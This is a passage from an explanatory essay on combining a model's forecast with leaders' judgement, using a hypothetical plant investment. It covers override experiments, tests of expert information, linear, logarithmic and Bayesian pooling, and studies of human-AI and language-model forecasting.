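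But people also believe they have control when they have none. In a 1975 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer, office workers bought $1 lottery tickets. Those who had picked their own ticket later wanted $8.67 on average to sell it, while those who had been handed one wanted $1.96, although the chance of winning was the same. In a study published in 2003 by Mark Fenton-O'Creevy and colleagues, 107 traders at London investment banks played a computer game in which they tried to influence a moving line by pressing keys that had no effect. The traders who thought they had the most influence tended to earn less in their jobs, and their managers rated them lower.

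These findings don't refute Van den Steen, because people have no control over lotteries or disconnected keys, while a chief executive has quite a lot of control. Francesca Gino, Zachariah Sharek and Don Moore found in 2011 that people overestimate their control when they have little but underestimate it when they have a lot. It therefore helps to separate the parts of a project that leaders can influence from those they can't. Van den Steen's argument applies to the effort of people who work with the company, and much less to customers who have never heard of its chief executive.

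Suppose the plant will succeed only if it opens on time and demand is high enough, and that these two things are independent. The model's 30% might come from a 50% chance of opening on time and a 60% chance of enough demand. The leaders plan to use their best engineers, which they think will raise the chance of opening on time to 80%. The plant's chance of success would then be

0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

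This is above the 40% needed to break even, so the leaders' control over the outcome could justify the override. It still doesn't support their estimate of 60%, which would require the engineers to eliminate every risk of delay. At 48%, the plant has an expected value of $8m. If taking the engineers off two other projects would cost the company more than $8m, it should leave them where they are.

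### What happened when companies honoured overrides

Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020) describes a 12-month trial of overrides at an American retailer of replacement car parts. An algorithm flagged parts that were selling too poorly to justify their shelf space, and the company's buyers could keep them. The buyers rejected more than half of the algorithm's choices, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* For each part, the company followed the algorithm in about 15% of stores, selected at random, and honoured the buyers' overrides in the rest.

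Honouring the buyers' overrides raised profitability by more than 23% for parts that were new to the market, according to George Mason University, but reduced it by 5.77% overall because the vast majority of parts were established or in decline. New parts have little sales history for an algorithm to use, but the buyers regularly asked people they knew at the manufacturers what was selling. Manufacturers see demand early because they supply the dealers, who do the repairs while a car is under warranty.

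An initiative's novelty is not enough reason for leaders to trust their own judgement over the model's. The plant resembles the new car parts in that the leaders want to go ahead with something the model would stop. But the buyers relied on contacts who had seen actual orders for the same parts. A company entering a new country may have no such source, in which case novelty weakens the model without giving the leaders any advantage over it. The buyers also made many small, reversible choices, so a few bad ones did little damage to the average. For the plant, it would help to know whether the leaders have evidence comparable to the manufacturers' order books, such as purchase commitments or a competitor's sales figures.

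The same researchers later got a better result by letting merchants at a spare-parts chain adjust the demand forecasts that an algorithm used to decide what to stock (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025, *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*). This raised profits by an average of 4.92% compared with leaving everything to the algorithm. The experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants. The average squared error of the forecasts fell from 5.98 to 2.35 for new products but hardly changed for established ones. About two-thirds of the profit gain came from the tenth of products with the highest total margins, and the adjustments reduced profits on some low-margin products.

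The merchants may have done better than the earlier buyers because they corrected an input instead of vetoing a decision. But the two experiments also involved different decisions, so comparing them can't show whether this was the reason.

Kesavan and colleagues also set out when an adjustment improves a forecast. Call the model's error ε and the manager's adjustment η. Ignoring any constant bias, the spread of errors after the adjustment is

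var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η)

Here "var" is the variance, a measure of how widely something varies, and "cov" is the covariance, which is negative when a manager tends to adjust down where the model is too high and up where it is too low. Every round of adjustments adds the noise var(η). The forecast improves only if the covariance is negative enough to outweigh that noise, so a manager with real private information can still make forecasts worse. In the experiment, the merchants' adjustments added about 2,361 to the variance and removed about 4,130, so they helped.

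The formula also shows that a large adjustment, such as doubling a 30% estimate, requires better information than a small one. If a manager's adjustments are typically half as large as the model's errors, they are worth making only if their correlation with those errors is stronger than −0.25. If they are as large as the errors, the correlation must be stronger than −0.5.

Evidence from hiring is less favourable to managers. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examines 15 firms that introduced a test to recommend applicants for low-skilled service jobs but let managers decide whom to hire. An earlier draft reports that the test, introduced at different times across 131 locations, increased how long workers stayed by about 15%. Among managers with similar applicants, those who appeared to overrule the recommendations more often ended up with worse hires. If overrides mostly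 reflected private information gained in interviews, these managers should have had better hires.

This comparison concerns averages, so some individual exceptions may have been excellent. Unlike the car-parts trial, it also did not randomly assign discretion to managers. Still, interviews plausibly give managers private information, and the managers who relied most on their own judgement did not benefit from it overall.

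### Testing whether an expert adds information

Someone can predict less accurately than a model and still know something useful. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an outcome depends on two factors, only one of which is in the model's inputs. The model uses that factor precisely. The expert can observe both factors but notices only whether each is favourable or unfavourable, and is also inconsistent. The model may be much more accurate overall, but the expert's forecast contains information about the second factor that no model could get from the recorded data, and comparing their accuracy would not reveal this.

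Alur and colleagues therefore compare cases that are identical in the model's inputs. Any model must give both cases the same estimate. If an expert can still tend to identify which one will turn out badly, the expert must be using something else. The test starts from the assumption that the expert adds nothing, which in statistical notation is

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

where Y is the outcome, Ŷ is the expert's forecast and X is the model's inputs. The formula means that once X is known, the forecast carries no further information about the outcome.

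To test the assumption, the researchers match cases into pairs and count the expert's errors. Then they toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap the expert's two forecasts, and count the errors again. They repeat the swapping and counting 1,000 times. If the expert adds nothing, the real forecasts should do no better than the swapped ones. The p-value is roughly the share of the 1,000 rounds in which the swapped forecasts do at least as well as the real ones, with ties settled at random.

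Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals' emergency departments with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors decided whether to admit each patient, and a standard score estimated the patient's risk from nine characteristics, such as blood pressure. The doctors admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% of all patients turned out to need it. Their decisions were correct for 55% of patients, and they admitted 99% of the serious cases. Admitting only the patients who scored above 1 would have been correct for 60% and would have caught 98% of the serious cases.

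The doctors seem to have used information that the score lacks, so these figures do not justify replacing them with it. In 44 of 1,000 pairs of patients with identical characteristics, the doctors had admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two turned out to need admission. The doctors had admitted the right patient in 42 of those 44 pairs. The probability of this happening by luck is far below one in a thousand. The doctors could have asked about blood-thinning medicine, for example, which makes bleeding more dangerous and is not part of the score.

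#### An example with ten pairs

A hypothetical company has completed 20 projects. They form ten pairs, and the two projects in each pair had identical model inputs. Before each project, the leaders wrote down whether they expected it to succeed or fail.

| Number of pairs | Leaders' forecasts | Outcomes | Effect of swapping the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Same for both projects | Same or different | None |
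| 2 | Different | Same for both projects | None |
| 4 | Different | The project they favoured succeeded and the other failed | More errors |
| 1 | Different | The project they favoured failed and the other succeeded | Fewer errors |

Only the last five pairs are informative, because the leaders didn't distinguish between the projects in the first three and the outcomes didn't differ in the next two. The leaders were right about four of the five, but someone tossing a coin would do at least that well 6 times in 32, or about 19% of the time. They would get all five right 1 time in 32, or about 3% of the time. With only four informative pairs, even a perfect record would happen by luck 1 time in 16, or about 6% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold.

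Hospitals can run short of informative pairs as well. When Alur and colleagues used only 100 pairs, 6 were informative and the doctors were right about 5 of them, giving a p-value of 0.061. (Their random treatment of ties makes this lower than the 11% that the method in the example would give.)

A board is usually in a much worse position because it makes few large decisions, and no two are likely to look identical to a model. If it approves only projects it expects to succeed, its forecast for every completed project will be "success", and none of its pairs can be informative. Writing down probabilities helps with this, because forecasts of 55% and 80% differ even though both favour going ahead. A large company could also run the test on smaller decisions, such as store openings or product launches, though it would learn more about the managers who make those decisions than about the board.

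### When the expert's decision changes the outcome

Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not allow for forecasts that lead to actions affecting the outcome. Leaders' forecasts usually lead to such actions. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Discretion in the Loop* when they adapted the test for student advisers at Georgia State University. The advisers took part in a randomised trial of intensive advising supported by algorithmic warnings about students at risk. At Georgia State, students in the programme got better grades and were more likely to graduate within six years, but none of the other ten institutions in the trial showed significant benefits.

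The advisers recorded which of 20 kinds of action they took at each meeting, such as correcting a timetable or recommending careers counselling. Schechtman and colleagues matched students whose administrative records were similar and checked whether the advisers' actions still predicted the students' results. Five kinds of action did, and they made up 67% of all actions taken.

That doesn't mean the advisers had private information in two-thirds of cases. An action can predict a result because the adviser had learned something about the student, because the action changed the result, or because students who already plan to return next term are more likely to ask for help with their timetable. Schechtman and colleagues prove that records of actions and results cannot separate these explanations without further assumptions. Three of the five kinds of action were associated with lower grades,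 which might mean that the advice was harmful or that the advisers had noticed students in trouble.

The researchers read the advisers' notes, which often mentioned personal circumstances or money problems that the records left out. In one example, adapted from a real case, a student had a medical condition that made long walks impossible, so the adviser arranged a timetable with classrooms close together. The adviser had both private information, since the condition was missing from the student's record, and control, since they could arrange the timetable around it.

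The researchers also found no significant link between what advisers did in a student's first year and whether the student was still enrolled or had graduated after four years. They suspect that the effect of a single year's advice is no longer detectable after that long. A company would have the same difficulty with a plant that takes five years to succeed or fail. If it succeeds after an override, the leaders may have known something the model didn't, made it happen or been lucky, and the result alone won't show which.

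### Questions to answer in writing

Leaders who can't test their judgement statistically can still state the reason for an override precisely enough for somebody else to check. "We know this market" is too vague, but a colleague can check "Two customers have signed letters of intent for 70% of the output" by reading the letters. If the reason is control over the outcome, the leader can state a specific action, such as moving six named engineers to the plant by March, and the part of the project it should improve.

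The leaders should next find out whether the model's inputs already reflect the fact, perhaps in another form. A model that doesn't use letters of intent may still capture much of the information in them if it uses the customers' credit ratings and past orders. The analyst who built the model can usually check this in an afternoon. If the leaders know of a fault in the model, they should also say whether correcting it would raise or lower the estimate.

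The next question, and the one people most often skip, is how often the same thing was true of initiatives that failed. Suppose 6 of the 20 comparable plants succeeded, and the leaders find that 5 of those 6 had letters of intent, which seems to support their judgement. If 12 of the 14 failures also had letters, then only 5 of the 17 plants with letters succeeded. That is 29%, close to the 30% success rate for all 20 plants, so the letters make no real difference. If only 2 of the failures had letters, then 5 of the 7 plants with letters succeeded, or 71%, and the leaders have found something important, though using so few cases to revise a probability takes some care.

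Many facts will have no such record. The leaders can then ask people who worked on failed plants whether those plants also had letters of intent, and what became of the letters.

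## How can two conflicting estimates be combined into one?

After the leaders have stated their reasons and a colleague has checked them, the company may still have two estimates of the plant's chance of success, 30% from the model and 60% from the leaders. It can combine them into a pooled estimate, which is one probability computed from several by a stated rule. The plant needs a 40% chance of success to break even, and defensible rules give pooled estimates from 39% to 66%. Most of that spread comes from different assumptions about how much information the model and the leaders share.

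### Averaging the probabilities

The simplest rule is a weighted average, which statisticians call linear pooling. If w is the weight on the model, between 0 and 1, then

pooled estimate = 0.30w + 0.60(1 − w) = 0.60 − 0.30w

Equal weights give a pooled estimate of 45%, and the plant then has an expected value of $5m. When w is two thirds, the pooled estimate falls to 40% and the expected value falls to zero. A company that gives the model twice as much weight as its leaders would therefore be indifferent about the plant, and one that gives the model more weight than that should turn it down.

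### Averaging the log-odds

The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. The model's 30% is odds of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, and the leaders' 60% is odds of 1.5. Logarithmic pooling averages the logarithms of the odds, which, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains, is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds:

pooled odds = (0.3/0.7)^w × (0.6/0.4)^(1 − w)

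With equal weights, the pooled odds are the square root of 0.43 × 1.5, or about 0.80. Dividing 0.80 by 1.80 gives a probability of about 44.5%. The decision changes when the model's weight passes 65%, so the choice between the two averages hardly matters for this plant.

The choice between logarithmic pooling and a plain average matters a great deal when one estimate is close to 0% or 100%. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), one expert gives an event a 0.1% chance and another gives it 50%. Logarithmic pooling gives about 3%, while the plain average is about 25%. Logarithmic pooling makes sense if the first expert knows of a nearly insurmountable obstacle, such as a permit the government has already refused. It is dangerous if people state extreme numbers carelessly, because a single estimate of exactly 0% makes the pooled estimate 0% whatever anyone else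 thinks.

### Treating the leaders' information as evidence

Both averages treat the leaders' 60% as a rival forecast. The Bayesian rule starts from the model's estimate and asks how far the leaders' private information should move it:

new odds = model's odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is the chance of seeing that evidence if the plant will succeed, divided by the chance of seeing it if the plant will fail. The model's odds are 0.43 and the break-even odds are 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, so the leaders need evidence with a ratio of at least 1.56 to reach break-even. A fact true of 70% of successful plants and 45% of failed ones would be just about strong enough. To justify their own estimate of 60%, they need a ratio of 3.5, such as a fact true of 70% of successes and 20% of failures.

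In the letters-of-intent example, 5 of the 6 successful plants and 2 of the 14 failures had letters, so the ratio is (5/6)/(2/14), or 5.8, which again gives an estimate of 71%. With so few cases, a small change in the counts can move the ratio a lot. If 4 successes and 3 failures had had letters, the ratio would have been 3.1 and the estimate 57%.

Leaders can multiply the ratios for several pieces of evidence only if the pieces are independent given how the plant turns out. Letters of intent and an encouraging customer survey are probably not independent if the same customers wrote the letters and answered the survey.

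### Why shared information matters

The Bayesian rule also shows what to do when the model and the leaders have each already updated on evidence of their own. Suppose both started from the same base rate and then saw independent evidence. The model's odds are the base-rate odds multiplied by the strength of its evidence, and the leaders' odds are the base-rate odds multiplied by the strength of theirs. Multiplying the two sets of odds together counts the base rate twice, so the company has to divide by it once:

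combined odds = (model's odds × leaders' odds) / base-rate odds

For the plant, the top of this fraction is 0.43 × 1.5, or 0.64. The answer then depends on the base rate.

| Shared base rate | Strength of the model's evidence | Strength of the leaders' evidence | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.29 | 4.5 | 66% |
| 30% | 1.00 | 3.5 | 60% |
| 40% | 0.64 | 2.25 | 49% |
| 50% | 0.43 | 1.5 | 39% |

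With a base rate of 25%, the combined estimate is higher than either original estimate because both originals, including the model's 30%, are above the base rate and so reflect evidence in the plant's favour. With a base rate of 50%, the model's estimate reflects fairly strong evidence against the plant and the leaders' estimate reflects weaker evidence for it, so the combined estimate is below break-even.

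Averaging the two estimates can be wrong in the 30% row. If the model's 30% is just the success rate of the 20 comparable plants, and the leaders started from that rate and adjusted it correctly for what they privately know, their 60% already includes everything in the model. Averaging it with the 30% would count the base rate twice. But using the 60% alone may also be a mistake, because leaders often fail to start from the base rate, like Kahneman's textbook team, or overrate their own evidence.

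The formula also fails if the evidence overlaps. If the model and the leaders both relied on the same market study, multiplying their odds counts the study twice. In the extreme case, they have identical information and differ only because at least one of them has misread it. Averaging is a sensible way to reduce such errors, whereas multiplying odds suits disagreements that come from having different information. Most real disagreements have both causes. Bordley (1982) found that a general Bayesian approach leads to a weighted average in some special cases and a geometric average in others, which fits the view that the rules follow from different assumptions.

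### Extremising

Suppose two forecasters start from a base rate of 50%, see independent evidence and each arrive at 70%. Their average is also 70%, but it doesn't reflect the combined strength of their evidence. A probability of 70% is odds of 2.33 to 1, and multiplying the two forecasters' odds gives 5.4 to 1, or 84%. Forecasting researchers therefore sometimes "extremise" a pooled estimate, which means moving it further from 50%, towards 0% or 100%, whichever is closer.

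*Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves that, for one type of pooled forecast, a small push away from the middle is more likely to help than to harm when forecasters differ in how much they know, but it also shows that a push is not guaranteed to help. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) adds that the push should be smaller when forecasters share more information, and that a pooled estimate sometimes needs to move towards the middle instead. It also argues that any pooling rule should take the base rate into account.

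For the plant, ignoring the base rate could be expensive. A common extremising formula is

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

where p is the average and a is a number above 1 that sets the strength of the push. With a = 2.5, the plant's 45% falls to 38%, and the company turns the plant down. But if the true base rate is 25% and the evidence is independent, the correct estimate is 66%, so the formula has pushed in the wrong direction. The push should be away from the base rate, and that is the same as away from 50% only when half of comparable projects succeed. Few large initiatives have a base rate that anyone knows well enough for this, so a company with one model and one leadership team has little reason to use a standard extremising formula.

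### When an average beats the model alone

A company could also ignore the leaders and use only the model. Whether averaging does better depends on the size of each side's errors and on how often they make the same ones. Suppose neither side is systematically too high or too low. Let r be the typical size of the leaders' errors divided by that of the model's, and let c be the correlation between the two sets of errors. A standard formula for the variance of a combination, which Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, set out for two forecasts, gives the average squared error of an equal average as a multiple of the model's:

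(1 + r² + 2cr) / 4

An equal average of the two estimates beats the model alone if r² + 2cr is below 3, where r is the ratio of the leaders' typical error to the model's and c is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are uncorrelated (c = 0), the average is better until the leaders' errors are 1.73 times as large as the model's. If c = 0.5, the limit is 1.30.

| Leaders' errors relative to the model's (r) | Squared error of the average if c = 0 | Squared error of the average if c = 0.5 |
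|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1.2 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| 1.5 | 0.81 | 1.19 |
| 2.0 | 1.25 | 1.75 |

Leaders who are clearly less accurate than the model can still improve its estimate if they make different mistakes. When their typical error is 1.5 times the model's (r = 1.5), averaging the two estimates equally cuts the model's squared error by 19% if the errors are uncorrelated, but raises it by 19% if the correlation is 0.5 (c = 0.5). At that same correlation, the best weight on the leaders' estimate is zero when their typical error is twice the model's (r = 2).

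A correlation of zero between the two estimates' errors is optimistic. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, notes that forecasts rarely fall on opposite sides of the truth because forecasters often use overlapping information and similar methods. Leaders and analysts, for example, often read the same business plan, and neither may foresee a recession. Large errors in one estimate can also make the average inaccurate, as in the Kickstarter tournament, where combining the best investor with the best model did worse than the model alone.

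The condition also assumes that neither side is biased, and leaders proposing a large project are often too optimistic. If their past estimates of success have been 15 points too high on average, their 60% should enter the calculation as 45%. The equally weighted average is then 37.5%, and the plant no longer breaks even. With equal weights, an average overestimate of more than 10 points would reverse the decision. Correcting a known bias can therefore matter more than choosing between linear and logarithmic pooling.

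### What studies of combining have found

In *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969, reprinted in Granger's collected essays in 2001), J. M. Bates and the economist Clive Granger argued for combining forecasts. They weighted two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers according to their past errors, and found that the combination could have a lower average squared error than either original. They observed that statisticians and businessmen usually tried to find the better forecast and discarded the other, which wasted information. The discarded forecast might use facts that the better one ignored, or assume a different relationship between the same facts. They warned that a difference in assumptions doesn't necessarily make the combination an improvement on the better forecast.

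Later studies mostly support combining estimates. *Combining forecasts*, a review of 30 comparisons, found that equally weighted combinations reduced errors by about 12.5% on average, with a range of 3% to 24%. These reductions are relative to the typical individual forecast, so a company that already knows which forecaster is best would gain less.

The study closest to the disagreement over the plant is *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (Blattberg and Hoch, 1990), which combined simple statistical models with managers' forecasts in five business forecasting situations. In all five, the combination beat both the model and the manager. On average, it raised R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts accounted for, by 0.09, or 16%, over the better of the two. This implies an increase from roughly 0.56 to 0.65. The study also assessed a simple rule that gives the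 model and the manager equal weight.

This is encouraging evidence for the 45%, but it comes from situations with enough repeated forecasts to measure R². Managers who forecast often also get frequent feedback, a condition for reliable intuition that strategic decisions usually don't meet. A leadership team's 60% for a new plant may be less accurate than those managers' forecasts, and the table above shows how quickly larger errors can remove the benefit of equal weights.

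#### Pooling with language models

In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) tested combined forecasts on 4,974 questions with known answers. Each question already had a probability from a prediction market, forecasting crowd or statistical model. The researchers corrected these forecasts for past miscalibration and added forecasts from four language models that could not search for information. The best language model alone had a Brier score almost 25% worse than the corrected forecasts, but combining all the forecasts improved on the corrected forecasts' score by 3.35% (95% confidence interval 1.80% to 4.90%).

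The language models helped more where few people had traded or forecast, perhaps because a small crowd misses more. They also helped more when they forecast independently. Showing a language model the existing probability first cut the measured value of combining by about half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072 on the Brier scale. The language models made their forecasts after the events had happened, so they may have had information about the outcomes. The researchers used only questions dated at least 31 days after each model's stated training cutoff, but they acknowledge that this can't rule out all such leakage.

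A language model's contribution to a pool also depends on the evidence it has read. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) gave language models search results collected while prediction-market questions were still open. All the models forecast less accurately than the market. Where the gap was largest, the researchers attributed nearly three times as much of it to missed public information as to misreading. Switching search services changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the models.

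Adding more language models has limited value if they make the same mistakes. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, found that many leading models' forecasts were highly correlated. The best groups contained accurate models that differed from one another, and xAI's Grok 4 contributed more than its share because its forecasts were less like the others'. If a company gives equal weight to the estimates of three similar chatbots and one leadership team, the chatbots get 75% of the weight for what may be little more than one independent estimate, which would be enough to reverse the decision about the plant.

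### Setting weights from a track record

If a company has recorded past estimates from both sides, it can give more weight to whichever has been more accurate. One of Bates and Granger's methods makes each weight inversely proportional to the forecaster's average squared error. In terms of r, the model's weight is

r² / (1 + r²)

If the leaders' errors have been 1.5 times as large as the model's, the model gets 69% of the weight and the pooled estimate is 39%. The decision changes when the leaders' errors are 1.41 times as large, which gives the model two thirds of the weight.

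But the company has to estimate r, and a dozen past decisions are far too few. Suppose the model and the leaders are equally accurate, so the right weight is 50%, and their errors are independent and normally distributed. After 12 decisions, the formula would give the model a weight between 23% and 77% in 95% of cases, so the pooled estimate for the plant could be between 37% and 53%. About one time in eight, chance alone would push the model's weight above two thirds and stop the plant.

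Weights that should be better in theory often do worse in practice than a simple average, a finding known as the forecast combination puzzle. The usual explanation, given in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Smith and Wallis, 2009), is that the weights are estimated from limited data and so contain error. Claeskens and colleagues show mathematically that random error in the weights usually makes the combined forecast less accurate, and may even make it less accurate than the original forecasts.

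*Combining Forecasts* (Elliott and Liao, 2025) gives a threshold for when to fit weights. With m forecasts and T past cases, fitting is worthwhile only if the squared error of an equal average exceeds that of the best possible weights by a proportion greater than (m − 1)/T. For two forecasts and 12 decisions, that is 1/12, or 8.3%. If r = 1.2 and c = 0.5, the equal average's squared error is only about 4.5% higher than the best possible, so the company would need at least 23 past decisions for fitting to be worthwhile. This assumes favourable conditions, including forecasters whose accuracy stays the same. A new chief executive or a rebuilt model would make much of the record irrelevant.

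Even a long record doesn't guarantee that fitted weights will beat a simple average. Elliott and Liao examined 6,648 groups of three economists who had forecast American economic growth for more than 40 of the same periods. When they tested the weights on new data, the simple average did better in about half the groups. Tiwari and colleagues used fitted weights only after 150 questions had been resolved.

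Some evidence favours weighting. Winkler and Makridakis (1983), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, tried five ways of estimating weights and found two that were more accurate than an unweighted average. According to a review by Wang and colleagues, results from that period showed that methods that ignored the correlations between errors did better than methods that estimated them. For short records, they recommend a simple average or weights that ignore the correlations.

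A company with a short record can use it without relying on it entirely. Derek Bunn proposed in 1975 that each forecaster's weight should be the probability that they will be the most accurate on a given occasion, starting from a prior opinion. Suppose the company starts by crediting each side with 10 imaginary wins, and the model is then closer in 9 of 12 real decisions. The model's weight is (10 + 9)/(20 + 12), or 59%, which makes the combined estimate for the plant 42%. Using only the 12 real decisions, the model's weight would be 75% and the combined estimate 37.5%. The number of imaginary wins is a judgement, but choosing it makes the company state how much evidence it would need to change its mind about who forecasts better.

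### Does the middle figure describe anything real?

An experienced leader might object that 45% matches no scenario that anyone has described or believes in. The model's 30% fits a coherent scenario in which the plant struggles to find customers, and the leaders' 60% fits an equally coherent one in which a large customer is ready to sign.

If both estimates concern the same plan and the same definition of success, nobody has to. Suppose the company thinks each account is equally likely to be right. Its overall chance of success is then

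0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.45

even though it is certain that one of the two accounts is correct. The 45% expresses uncertainty about which one, much as a doctor can give a patient a 45% chance of recovery without believing in a disease halfway between the two possible diagnoses.

The average also has a guaranteed advantage over picking one side at random. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) points out that the Brier score of an average forecast is better (lower) than the average of the separate Brier scores. If the plant succeeds, the 45% estimate scores 0.3025, while the two original estimates score 0.325 on average. If it fails, the figures are 0.2025 and 0.225. The advantage is 0.0225 either way, which is the square of half the gap between the estimates. A company would do better to follow the side that is right, but only if it knew in advance which side that was.

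The objection is correct when the two estimates answer different questions, such as the plant's chances with ordinary staffing and its chances with the company's best engineers. The 45% is then not the chance of success under either plan, so the company should choose a plan and get both estimates for it before combining them.

Averaging two estimates can mislead when the quantity depends on which account is true. Suppose a plant will sell 100,000 units a year if a large customer signs and 20,000 if it doesn't, with an even chance of each. The average is 60,000, but the plant will not sell that number in either case. A factory built for 60,000 units would be too small if the customer signs and three times as large as needed if it doesn't. To choose the plant's size, the company should keep both sales figures and their probabilities, and compare how each possible size would perform in each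 case.

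## What happens to leaders' decisions when they see the model's estimate?

Leaders often see the model's estimate, such as a 30% risk, at a meeting, where they discuss it and settle on a figure or simply on a decision. Companies rarely use a formula to combine the model's estimate with the leaders' own. In experiments, people who see a model's advice usually do better than people who work alone. But when the model is more accurate than they are, they tend to do worse than if they had followed it.

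### Are people and a model better together?

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) gathered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and people with the system's help. The researchers examined whether people did better with AI than without it, and whether the combination did better than either people or AI alone, which is called synergy.

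The 370 results are expressed as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores) and adjusted slightly for small samples. For example, if people alone average 60 points with a standard deviation of 10, and people with AI average 66.4, g is 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would score higher than about 74% of people without it.

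| Comparison | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for choices among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
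| The same, for creating open-ended content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

Which row matters depends on what the company would do instead of showing leaders the estimate. Few boards would let a model approve or reject a $40m plant by itself. If the leaders will decide either way, the relevant figure is 0.64, which supports showing them the estimate. The −0.54 matters when the company could realistically follow the model alone, as a retailer making thousands of stocking decisions could.

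In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to rely on the AI. They illustrate this with experiments that used the same design, participant pool and AI accuracy for different tasks. In classifying bird images, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and the two together 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right only 55% of the time, and the two together 69%.

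If the people and the AI judging the hotel reviews made independent errors, then by a rough calculation they would disagree about 48% of the reviews, and the AI would be right in 69% of those disagreements. To reach 69% accuracy overall, people must have chosen the correct answer in only about 60% of the disagreements. They could not tell when to defer to the AI, and would have done better by always deferring.

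Leaders looking at a 30% estimate have the same problem and less practice with it. The company usually won't know whether its leaders are more accurate than its model about new plants, so it can't tell whether letting them adjust the estimate will help or hurt.

Dividing the task might avoid the problem. For example, the model could estimate demand while the operations director estimates the construction time. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. The average synergy was 0.22, but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to conclude much from.

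The wider findings also have limits. The participants included doctors, students and people doing paid online tasks, and about 85% of the results concerned choices among fixed options, such as labelling an image. Few of the tasks resembled a decision about a large investment. The AI systems also predate today's language models by several years. The results varied widely, and about 98% of the variation in synergy reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average of −0.23 is a poor prediction for any particular company.

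### Whether people can learn when to rely on a model

The typical experiment in that collection gave people one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (2026) that this made synergy unlikely, because people had no way to learn when the AI was reliable. They reviewed all 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only 10 included conditions that told participants the correct answer after each case.

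Synergy averaged 0.12 in the results with feedback and −0.17 in those without. The estimated difference was 0.34, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.69, which the researchers call tentative evidence of a difference. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers. Synergy was then clearly negative without feedback, at −0.31, and 0.30 with it, although the second figure comes from only 24 results and its interval includes zero.

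Explanations alone may make advice more persuasive without helping people tell good advice from bad. But none of the studies randomly varied whether participants received feedback, so the studies that gave it may have differed in other ways. To check for this, Berger and colleagues added the original meta-analysis's other factors to their calculations one at a time, and the effects stayed in the same direction. They still call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

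Feedback on the plant would arrive after five years, if at all, so leaders who read a well-written explanation of the model's 30% estimate are in the position where synergy was worst. A company can partly make up for this by letting them practise on past projects. The analyst would show them the model's estimate for each project, ask for theirs and then reveal the outcome. The leaders must not already know the outcomes, so another company's projects may work better than their own.

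### Executives who consult AI

Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price a month ahead. Some then discussed the forecast with peers, while others consulted ChatGPT. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts became less accurate. Those who talked to peers became more conservative, and their forecasts became more accurate.

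Everyone forecast Nvidia's share price over the same month, so the finding about accuracy rests on a single outcome. If the price had jumped, the optimists would have looked more accurate. The shift towards optimism is better supported, since many people showed it and it doesn't depend on what the price did afterwards.

One explanation for the shift is how language models treat past prices. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the past 12 weeks of returns for ten anonymous shares and asked it to rank how they would perform the following week. They repeated this for 1,283 groups of shares. GPT-4o put the most weight on recent returns, as investors do. Returns tend to reverse over such short periods, so the shares it ranked higher tended to do worse the following week.

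In a separate test with 500 cases, GPT-4o forecast an average monthly return of 2.0%. The shares had averaged 1.38% in the data it received and went on to earn 1.12%. Its ranges were also too narrow: those meant to contain the actual return 80% of the time did so about 69% of the time, compared with 78% for ranges taken directly from the historical data. Changes to the instructions reduced the reliance on recent returns by about 30% at best. Chen and colleagues found similar patterns when they asked two other companies' models to forecast the whole market. All of these models are now old, so a company would have to test the one it uses. Until it has, it is risky to estimate demand for a new plant by giving a chatbot three years of rising sales figures.

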